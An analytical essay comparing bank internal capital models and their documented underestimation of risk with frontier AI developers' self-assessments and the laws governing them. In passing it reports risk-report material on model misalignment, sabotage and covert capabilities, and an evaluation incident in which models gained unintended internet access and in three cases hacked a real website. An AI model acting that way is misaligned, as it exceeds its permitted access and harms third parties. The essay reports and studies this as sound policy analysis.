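# Bank internal models as a template for regulating AI developers' self-assessments of risk

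## How banks and AI developers come to assess their own risks

In bank regulation, an internal model is a bank's own statistical model of the losses it may suffer. The bank's supervisor is the public authority that inspects the bank and can overrule it. Once the supervisor has approved the model, the model's output determines how much capital the bank must have. Large banks have been allowed to use internal models this way in some form since 1996, but supervisors have been withdrawing parts of that permission since 2013.

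Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to assess their own risks in a similar way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a policy under which they test their models for dangerous abilities, judge how much risk remains, and decide whether to release a model based partly on that judgment. Laws in California and the European Union already require some of this, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

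Banks and AI developers both assess their own risks: each firm estimates the risk it creates, and a regulator or the firm itself uses that estimate to decide what the firm must do. Self-assessment in banking is thirty years old and has been through one severe financial crisis, while the AI version is about as old as the first laws on it. The people designing the AI version could learn from banking if the two work alike in the ways that matter.

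### Capital and risk weights

A bank lends out mostly borrowed money, and it owes its depositors and other lenders a fixed sum whatever happens to its loans. Capital is the rest of its funding, which comes from the owners through the shares they bought and the profits they left in the business. The bank lends this money out too, although bankers talk of "holding" capital. When borrowers default, the owners lose first, so a bank with $1,000 million of assets and $50 million of capital can lose $50 million before anyone else loses money. Regulators set a minimum because owners would otherwise tend to choose less capital, since borrowed money raises their return in good years.

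A bank with riskier assets needs a thicker cushion. Regulators therefore multiply the value of each asset by a weight for its riskiness and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio is the bank's capital divided by that total. International rules have required a ratio of at least 8% since 1988, and they now add further buffers.

Suppose the bank above owns $300 million of government bonds with a weight of 0%, $250 million of loans to other sound banks at 20%, and $450 million of loans to companies at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 450 = $500 million. Its capital is $50 million, so its capital ratio is 50 ÷ 500, or 10%. It needs $40 million of capital, so it has $10 million to spare.

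Those weights come from the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets them from simple observable features and every bank uses the same ones. The approach is easy to check but crude. A loan to a solid manufacturer and a loan to a struggling one can carry the same weight, although the second pays more interest, which gives the bank a reason to prefer it. The consultancy Grant Thornton describes the latest revision as an attempt to make the weights more sensitive to risk while relying less on credit-rating agencies. It notes that banks must now investigate their borrowers themselves to confirm that a rating makes sense, so even the standardised approach involves a little of the bank's own judgment.

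An internal model lets in a great deal more. Say the bank's records lead it to put the probability of default on its company loans, the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year, at 0.5%. The bank enters that figure in a formula that regulators published in 2004. With PD for the probability of default, L for the share of a defaulted loan that the bank loses, R for the assumed tendency of borrowers to fail together, Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and m for an adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital needed per dollar lent is:

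K = L × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

The long expression in the brackets converts the default rate in an average year into the rate in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. For borrowers who default at 0.5% in an average year, the bad-year rate is about 9.8%. If the bank loses 45 cents on each defaulted dollar, it loses 4.4% of the loans that year. The formula subtracts the 0.2% that the bank should expect to lose in an average year and cover from its income, then increases the remainder by a third for a loan with two and a half years to run. The bank therefore needs 5.6 cents of capital per dollar of loans, which is 8% of a risk weight of 70%.

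Here is what different estimates do to the same bank. Only the weight on the company loans changes.

| Estimated probability of default | Weight on company loans | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio | Minimum capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standardised approach) | 100% | $500m | 10.0% | $40.0m |
| 1% | 92% | $465m | 10.7% | $37.2m |
| 0.5% | 70% | $363m | 13.8% | $29.1m |
| 0.25% | 49% | $273m | 18.3% | $21.8m |

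The loans and the owners' $50 million are the same in every row. Before reaching the minimum, the bank could make another $125 million of company loans with the standard weight, or about $376 million with an estimate of 0.5%. A bank that lends to safer companies deserves the extra room, which was the argument for internal models, but a bank that has only convinced itself that its borrowers are safer gets the same room.

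Regulators still kept control of much of the calculation. In the simpler version of the approach, the bank estimates only the probability of default, while regulators set the loss on a defaulted loan, the formula, the once-in-a-thousand-years standard and the 8%. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates the loss. Trading models leave more to the bank, because the bank's model produces the loss figure and the supervisor multiplies it by a set factor.

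The system has three parts, which the rules call pillars. Pillar 1 is the minimum capital requirement just described. Under Pillar 2, supervisory review, the supervisor examines how the bank assesses all its risks, including those the formulas miss, and can demand more capital. Pillar 3 requires the bank to publish information about its risks so that investors can judge them and charge a risky bank more for its funding.

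The international rules on banks' internal models come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards have no legal force until countries write them into law. Its first accord, in 1988, gave every bank the same fixed risk weights. In 1996 it let banks use their own models for trading losses, based on value-at-risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1%. The 2004 accord let banks use their own models for lending too, where most banks run most of their risk. After the financial crisis, the Committee moved to restrict internal models. In 2013 it published exercises in which banks gave the same hypothetical portfolios quite different risk weights, and by 2016 it was proposing to withdraw internal models from whole classes of lending. A GlobalCapital column from the time, *Basel isn't trying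 to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, argued that the real aim was abolition. The December 2017 settlement let banks keep some of their models, under an output floor that stops their risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, an article in the trade magazine Risk.net, reports that the constraints have pushed large lenders to consider giving up their own models altogether.

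### What AI developers write about their models

Nobody has handed AI developers a formula. They have produced three kinds of document instead, and a newcomer can easily confuse them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it assesses and what it will do at each level of risk. In it, the developer typically names a few kinds of catastrophe, describes the model abilities that would make each more likely, and states what protections it will have in place by the time a model has those abilities. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

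A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and gives its test results, including those for dangerous abilities. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged the model well below the company's human researchers in automated AI research. Anthropic also kept the same biological safeguards as for the previous version because it was not certain of its judgment in that area.

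A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Such reports are very new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, published a pilot report in October 2025 as practice for obligations that the company expected to face under its own policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current policy. It explains how it differs from a system card: it covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only employees use; it considers safeguards and security as well as abilities; and it gives an overall rating for each of four dangers. These are sabotage by AI models inside important organisations, AI that automates and speeds up research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of these weapons. The company plans a new report every three to six months.

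For each danger, Anthropic asks how much risk its own models add to what other developers' models already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second question matters because a company could score well on the first just by being no more careless than its rivals. The February ratings were "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and known weapons, and low "with substantial uncertainty" for new weapons. Anthropic then concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Banks don't have to make that kind of judgment with their models, because regulators decided how much risk of failure society should tolerate when they chose the once-in-a-thousand-years standard.

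The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, covers the period to 15 July and argues its case on misalignment (models acting on aims that their makers would reject) in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not do much harm while hiding it. Others hold that the misalignment the company knows about does little expected harm, that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the step that ties them together. Anthropic splits the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that pervades a model, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and breaks each into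 three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Banks break down credit risk in a similar way. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the amount outstanding, times the share of it that the bank fails to recover. A bank fills in this formula with figures drawn from thousands of past loans, such as a 0.5% probability of default and a 45% share lost. Anthropic's claims instead use "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied. Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, which is true but of doubtful use when nobody can measure the terms.

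Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". By Mowshowitz's account, the eight claims alone would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less sure of them. An evaluation had given models unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three cases a model hacked a real website. Anthropic found this only in a retrospective review, after a similar failure at OpenAI. Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating but rejects some of the reasoning, in particular the claim that the company's list of eight routes to disaster is complete enough to support the conclusion.

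Anthropic also disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than any model it was selling. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of that model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but says the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

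A correction in the same report is perhaps more informative than the ratings. In February, Anthropic had counted real-time filters among its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Those filters had been off for a large body of contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, and in August the company downgraded its February assessment. That assessment had been wrong about Anthropic's own systems, the one subject a firm should know better than any outsider. To its credit, the company disclosed the error to the public itself.

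Most current AI practice does not estimate risk in the banking sense. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that proper risk modelling combines scenarios (the causal steps from a hazard to a harm) with estimates of how likely and how severe each one is. Published AI work mostly measures what models can do. A score on a test of biological knowledge is a starting input to a risk calculation, but it doesn't measure how many people might try to build a weapon or how many would succeed. The August report goes further by considering routes to harm and safeguards, but it doesn't produce a numerical estimate of risk. The company had no agreed method for doing so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and finds that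 developers' practices often fit badly with established risk-management standards.

### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above set levels of computing power and revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers must review the framework every year. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

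The law also requires developers to send California's emergency services office a confidential summary of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule with the office. Internal use matters because companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers need not hand over the underlying test data, and that the law gives the state no independent way to verify what it receives. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can ask for the loan files.

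New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows the California text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can already register, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The office that will run the scheme is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

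Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives more detail on these duties, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety and security framework and send the Commission's AI Office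 a report with their risk analysis for each model they put on the market. They have to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Touzet and colleagues observe that the Code explicitly calls for risk modelling. A developer must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, though Kwon and Casper interpret this as letting the developer decide which changes are material.

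In Basel terms, this is mostly Pillar 3 with a little of Pillar 2. Developers must assess their risks, document them and make disclosures, and authorities can read some of the documents. Pillar 1 has no counterpart, because none of the four regimes prescribes a method for turning evidence into an estimate or sets a level of risk that a developer may not exceed. The European Code comes closest to setting such a limit, because signatories undertake not to go ahead with a model whose risks fail their acceptance criteria, but they write the criteria themselves. Anthropic changed two of its own thresholds between its last two reports, for automated research and for new weapons, possibly for good reasons, whereas a bank that wants the 2004 formula changed has to persuade the Basel Committee.

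The companies therefore still make the largest decisions themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic made that choice on its own judgment and could reverse it the same way.

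*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 conference paper, compares the oversight of frontier AI with bank regulation before the 2008 crisis and adapts the reforms that followed to AI. Touzet and colleagues, after comparing AI with finance and four other industries, outline a scheme in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators check the results against limits set in advance.

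The most important similarity between banks and AI developers is that both hold the best evidence about their own risks and have a reason to underestimate them. A bank knows its borrowers better than its supervisor does, and a developer has the model, the test results and logs of the model's recent behavior. A regulator that relied on crude outward features instead would discard that evidence. But a low risk estimate lets a bank lend more on the same capital, and it lets a developer release sooner and spend less on safeguards. The question is whether a regulator can use what the firm knows without letting this incentive bias the assessment.

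## What happened when banks' own estimates set their capital

German banks provided an unusually direct test of that incentive. For several years they estimated how likely companies were to default, and only some of those estimates affected how much capital the banks had to hold. Economists could compare both sets of estimates with what later happened to the companies. The results are easier to understand if you know why regulators wanted banks' estimates.

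### Fine rules and enforceable rules

A bank might lend $100 to each of two companies, one with a 0.25% probability of default and one with 1%. A fixed risk weight of 100% requires $8 of capital for each loan. If the safer loan earns 60 cents a year after funding costs and expected defaults, and the riskier one earns $1.10, the owners earn 7.5% on the capital behind the safer loan and almost 14% on the capital behind the riskier one. The bank therefore earns a higher return on its capital by turning the safer borrower away. The 2004 formula instead requires about $3.90 for the safer loan and $7.40 for the riskier one, which makes the return roughly 15% on both.

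Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, liken risk-based capital requirements to making polluters pay for their pollution. They argue that such requirements would clearly be better than a flat rate if supervisors could see every borrower's true risk. They have doubts because supervisors can't, and they draw on a 2001 argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer about why governments so often ban things they could tax.

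One example Glaeser and Shleifer give is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A tax would let the keenest customers pay extra and still buy, while a ban would not. But to enforce the tax, an inspector must find out whether the shop recorded Sunday's sales as Saturday's. To enforce the ban, the inspector only has to check whether the shop is open. Suppose the inspector gains A from proving a violation, proving one in court costs c, and discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K. The inspector will enforce the ban whenever A is greater than c, but will pursue the tax only when A is greater than c + K. If A falls between the two, the tax restrains nobody, and the ban is better if the unrestrained activity does more harm than good. If A is above c + K, the tax is better. The argument depends on the cost of catching a cheat, so it isn't a general reason to prefer crude rules.

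A fixed risk weight, like a ban, is easy to check. The supervisor has to confirm little more than that the borrower is a company and that the loan is as large as the bank reports. To check an estimate of 0.5%, the supervisor has to know whether it should have been 0.7%. Many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters in total, according to Behn and colleagues. When regulators let banks use these models to set capital, they were betting that supervisors would have the resources to check them.

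### German loans under both systems

Basel II, the 2004 accord, took effect in Germany in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 applied to use their own models for lending. These were mostly large banks, and they made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, and only after a bank had used a model internally for at least three years. Once switched, a portfolio could not go back, and banks could not move individual loans in or out. So for several years a bank could have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others that still carried the fixed weight, and it reported a probability of default for both.

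Behn and colleagues followed these loans from 2008 to 2012 in the German central bank's register, which covers exposures of at least €1.5 million. The table shows the average default rate the 45 banks predicted for the following year and the actual rate.

| Year | Estimate set capital: predicted | Estimate set capital: actual | Fixed weight: predicted | Fixed weight: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
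| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |
| All years | 1.76% | 2.59% | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The estimates banks used to set capital were too low in every year, through a recession and the recovery that followed. Estimates that weren't used to set capital were about right in 2008 and somewhat too pessimistic afterwards. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues put the underprediction at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The later figures average 0.83 points, with single years ranging from 0.3 to 1.5.

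The two groups of borrowers might have differed in ways that misled the banks. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, when only one had switched the relevant portfolio. Both banks were estimating the same event, because German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, estimates that set capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that didn't. For a typical borrower, a gap of that size reduces the capital requirement from about 6% of an unsecured loan to 5.2%.

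As a result, risk weights averaged 49% on the loans that had switched, whereas the same formula would have given 59% on the loans still waiting. Losses were higher on the switched loans, but initial write-offs were almost equal, at 0.51% and 0.49%. For loans to the same company, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year. Final losses, which include banks' later corrections to whole portfolios, were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on the portfolios that had switched. The cautious conclusion is that the switched loans were at least as risky as the others and had less capital behind them.

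Banks also charged more interest on the loans that had switched, 8.8% on average against 7.9%. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about risk that they weren't reporting. This is the weakest evidence in the study, partly because the register doesn't record interest rates and the researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts. Their same-company comparison of rates also has far fewer observations than the default estimates, 1,677 against 50,798. And a bank can charge a borrower more because the borrower can't get a loan elsewhere.

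The errors were largest where banks gained the most from them, which is better evidence of a motive. Required capital rises fastest with the estimated probability of default when borrowers are very safe, so a bank saves the most capital by lowering its estimates for them. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by their estimates puts those with overly low estimates in the lowest group. But it would also put those with overly high estimates in the highest group, and banks predicted too few defaults there as well. Banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year, and the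 banks with the most capital overestimated defaults.

The bias appeared in new loans. Banks underestimated defaults by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Banks did not lower their default estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched to internal models, which a supervisor would probably have noticed. They couldn't alter an approved model without permission, but they could influence its inputs. Some inputs were matters of judgment, such as the quality of a company's management, and a supervisor would find very little evidence if a loan officer left out a bad impression of a borrower.

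The evidence that the gap was wider where banks had more discretion is suggestive at best. Behn and colleagues compared the simpler version of the approach with the advanced version, in which banks also estimate the loss on a default. Loans under the advanced version tended to have lower risk weights and higher losses, as expected if discretion was the problem. But in the last three years banks underestimated defaults by more under the simpler version, perhaps because the default estimate was the only figure they could influence. The researchers had too little data to confirm these results with the controls they used elsewhere.

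If actual default rates had replaced the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital by a rough calculation, a 76% increase on what they were required to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of that came from the supposedly safest quarter of the loans.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and one explanation they consider involves no dishonesty. When several banks compete to lend to a company, the one that most underestimates its risk can offer the best terms and is likely to make the loan. That bank then ends up holding the loans it was too optimistic about, even if its estimates are right on average across all the companies it assessed. Economists call this the winner's curse. The researchers think the interest rates are evidence against this being the full explanation, but the bank ends up short of capital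 either way.

Supervisors would have struggled to detect any of this. They examined hundreds of models one at a time, with few defaults to judge each one by, and they did not see the interest rates. The researchers could pool data from 45 banks over five years.

### Trading desks and other countries

Outcomes are known sooner in trading. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate value-at-risk at the 99% level should lose more than that figure 0.63 times per quarter on average, however much risk it takes. Supervisors call these losses "exceptions". Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 per quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but the rate was 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

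Volatile markets alone would explain many of the exceptions in those years, so Begley and colleagues tested whether a bank had more of them when its own equity was low, after allowing for that bank's usual record and for conditions common to all banks in the quarter. They found that a bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during it. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that this amounts to understating risk by about 20%. Banks have a motive to do this, because a low risk estimate reduces their required capital immediately, while the penalty for too many exceptions comes later and may never come if markets stay calm. The effect was mostly confined to quarters when the whole banking system was under strain. In the last three months of 2008, the same shortfall in equity went with 4.35 extra exceptions.

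A bank that the crisis caught unprepared could have had both a bad model and shrinking equity without intending to mislead anyone. To distinguish deliberate underreporting from honest error, Begley and colleagues used the rule that supervisors step up their scrutiny once a bank has five exceptions in a year. Banks below that threshold have more reason to avoid another exception than banks already heading past it. Banks heading past it averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks below it. The difference is striking, but only 24 of the quarterly observations lie between this threshold and the next one, at ten exceptions, and a bank with a poor model would also keep having exceptions. The link between exceptions and low equity is more convincing.

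Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, studied 115 banks from 21 OECD countries that eventually received permission to use their own models for lending. They compared each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets before and after approval. The ratio fell after approval, even after allowing for changes in what the banks owned, and the falls were particularly large at weakly capitalised banks. They conclude that modelling choices and better measurement can't fully explain the fall.

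This is weaker evidence than the German study. A bank with safe borrowers should see its risk weights fall when it moves to an internal model, even if it estimates risk honestly, and bank-wide totals don't show which estimates turned out wrong. The two economists described the work in their VoxEU column as a first step towards telling accidental underestimation from strategic modelling, which seems right. The work adds breadth, since the pattern at weakly capitalised banks matches the one in Germany.

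### What the estimates got right

Risk weights can differ between banks for good reasons. Banks lend to different borrowers in different economies, and a bank with better records can distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones that would otherwise get the same fixed weight. Regulators also intended internal models to reduce capital requirements slightly, to compensate banks for the cost of building them. The intended discount was small in the German data, where the formula would have given the loans still waiting for approval an average weight of 59.0%, compared with 61.6% under the standardised approach.

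The approved German models were also somewhat better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. The banks could rank borrowers sensibly by risk even though their risk estimates were too low overall. A regulator can correct a general underestimate from outside more easily than a useless ranking.

In an earlier version of their study, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) tested whether capital ratios predicted which banks would fail between 2007 and 2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio (capital divided by total unweighted exposure) when the risk of a crisis was low. When that risk was high, the leverage ratio was more reliable. The risk weights therefore contained information that the leverage ratio lacked, but that information was least dependable in the conditions that capital is mainly meant for.

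There may have been economic gains too. The German banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest, especially to borrowers they rated as safe. Behn and colleagues don't judge whether that was worth the lower capital. The system favoured the largest banks, which could afford to build the models.

The German data end in 2012, before the main reforms. Jens Weidmann, then head of Germany's central bank, said in 2014 that the Basel Committee aimed to curtail banks' leeway in weighting risk. The 2017 settlement added the output floor, raised the lowest probability of default that a bank may use, and narrowed banks' modelling choices. The European Central Bank also began inspecting models on site. These steps address the faults that the researchers found, and they probably had some effect. But Behn and colleagues doubt that better models or more supervisors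 would be enough. They argue that even if supervisors built the models themselves, banks would change their behaviour in response and the models would become less accurate.

### What this predicts for AI developers

Suppose a law let a frontier AI developer's own risk estimates decide which safeguards it needed or whether it could release a model. The evidence from banks suggests that these estimates would be most optimistic where a small change of judgment removed a large obligation. Banks face this situation with their safest borrowers, and a developer would face it when a model was just below the level of ability at which its framework requires expensive security or a delay. Like banks short of capital, the developers least able to bear the obligation would have the strongest temptation to underestimate risk, perhaps because a rival was ahead or their safeguards weren't ready.

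Bias in an AI developer's self-assessment would probably enter through judgments that no policy spells out, such as how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether an odd result is a warning or a fluke. A reviewer who checked only that the developer had followed its own framework could miss this bias, just as supervisors could approve a bank's model and still receive risk estimates that were too low.

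Competition could have the same effect even if no developer deliberately understates its risk. If several developers reach similar abilities at about the same time, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the danger, the one that underestimates it most is likely to release first. This is the winner's curse again, except that the consequences may fall on people who weren't competing.

All of this is a prediction. Behn and colleagues had about 238,000 estimates that set capital, some 6,000 defaults to check them against, and other estimates by the same banks that did not affect capital. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Developers have published only a handful of risk reports, they give most of their ratings in words, and the catastrophes in question have not happened. Developers may also care more about being right than banks did, since some of their staff joined because they were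 worried about these dangers.

Anthropic decided in August to rate its misalignment risk higher than its main claims required. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, which concerns how a developer would rate its models if the rating decided what it could sell. No law attached an obligation to Anthropic's rating. The German banks were likewise accurate or slightly pessimistic about loans still waiting for approval.

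A regulator could measure part of the effect without waiting for a disaster. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year did not require knowing whether the company later defaulted. Similarly, two equally qualified teams could assess the same AI model with the same access, while only one team's answer determined the developer's obligations. If that team's estimates were consistently lower across many models, the difference would show how much the incentive was lowering them, but not which team was right about the risk.

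## Whether events can test a risk estimate

Someone has to compare the estimates with later events to find out which team was right. Bank supervisors call this backtesting, and it has been part of the rules for trading models since 1996. Backtesting suits trading unusually well because a bank gets a new forecast and a new result every working day.

### The traffic-light rule

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) has each bank compare its daily value-at-risk with the profit or loss that follows. Every quarter the supervisor counts the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the value-at-risk, over the latest 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model at the 99% level would average 2.5 exceptions. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone, which affects the multiplier the supervisor applies to the model's loss figure.

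| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current rule | Chance if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers only 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The current rule, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same boundaries. Its multipliers look much lower because they apply to a different, more demanding measure of loss.

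A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, or five a year on average. The chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of zero to four exceptions add up to 43.9%, so a bank with this model will be in the green zone in almost half of all years. If trading results follow a normal distribution, this model understates value-at-risk by about 12%, and a model that covers 97% of days understates it by about 19%, close to the understatement that Begley and colleagues estimated for weakened banks. The model that covers 97% of days still gets a green result in 12.8% of years.

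A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the supervisor set it at three exceptions, it would flag 88% of the 98% models but also 46% of the accurate ones. More data would help. With 1,000 days of data and the same method of setting the boundary, a 98% model would pass only about 10% of the time, but the bank would probably have changed both its positions and its model during those four years.

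The Committee knew all this in 1996 but kept the test because it preferred a limited rule to pure judgment. It put the burden of proof on banks in the yellow zone, which should generally face a higher multiplier unless they can show that their models are sound. The calculation also assumes that each day's result is independent of the next, but one sudden change in markets can cause several exceptions in a row.

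### Loans and losses with few records

Supervisors have much less data for testing a bank's estimates of lending risk. Suppose a bank lends to 300 large companies, each with a true probability of default of 0.1% a year. It should expect about three defaults in ten years. If the true probability were 0.2%, it should expect about six, but it would still see three or fewer about 15% of the time. Real defaults also cluster in recessions, so ten years of records may contain only one or two informative episodes. The advanced version also requires loss estimates, for which the bank would have about three examples.

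The 2017 settlement therefore withdrew the advanced version for loans to banks, other financial institutions and companies with annual revenue above €500 million. Banks may still estimate how likely these borrowers are to default, but regulators set the loss assumed if they do. The Committee withdrew internal models altogether for holdings of shares. It kept the advanced version for household lending, where a large bank sees thousands of defaults a year. Default estimates for safe borrowers remain hard to check, and *Credit risk* (2026), guidance from the BIS, which hosts the Committee, treats validating portfolios with few defaults as a separate topic.

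The Committee went further with operational risk, the risk of loss from failed systems, human error, fraud and lawsuits, and abolished the models in the 2017 settlement. The 2004 accord had let banks model this risk to the same once-in-a-thousand-years standard as loans. A bank could begin with as little as three years of its own loss records, supplemented by other banks' losses and its experts' scenarios. A few enormous losses determined the estimate, and most banks had never had one. After the crisis the Committee concluded that banks had held too little capital for operational losses, and that losses from misconduct and weak controls were especially hard to model. A standard formula now sets the capital requirement from the size of a bank's business and its losses over the past ten years, though national regulators may choose to ignore those losses.

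Operational risk is the closest thing in banking to what AI developers are trying to assess. The harm comes from the firm's own systems and from people who abuse them, and the worst cases matter more than all the others combined. Bank regulators tried letting banks' own estimates of this risk set their legal obligations and gave up, even though banks had thousands of small losses to start from. Letting a developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk set its legal obligations would repeat that approach under harder conditions.

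### No catastrophes to count

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these estimates are about, so there are no outcomes to compare them with. A record without catastrophes still provides some evidence. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 with this confidence therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an event. If one event occurred, it would take about 47,000 trials.

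It isn't obvious what should count as a trial. If each new model is a trial, a developer that releases ten a year needs 3,000 years to accumulate enough trials. If each conversation is a trial, there are billions of them, but the acceptable risk per conversation shrinks in proportion, so the extra trials don't help. A year without a catastrophe only limits the rate to three catastrophes a year, however many conversations there were.

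The trials aren't independent either. Copies of a model are identical, so they all share any flaw. Suppose a developer runs each of three models 10,000 times, enough to reveal a certain flaw if a model has it, and never finds that flaw. Those 30,000 runs amount to only three trials of whether the next model will have it. Three clean results are compatible, at the same 95% confidence, with the flaw appearing in up to 63% of new models.

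The trials also differ from one another. The next model will probably be more capable than any in the record, and people will give it harder work and more access. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a model's abilities also depend on how users prompt it and which tools and other systems it works with, so the same model can pose different risks in two companies' products. A bank's borrowers also change over the years, though rarely as much as AI models do between releases.

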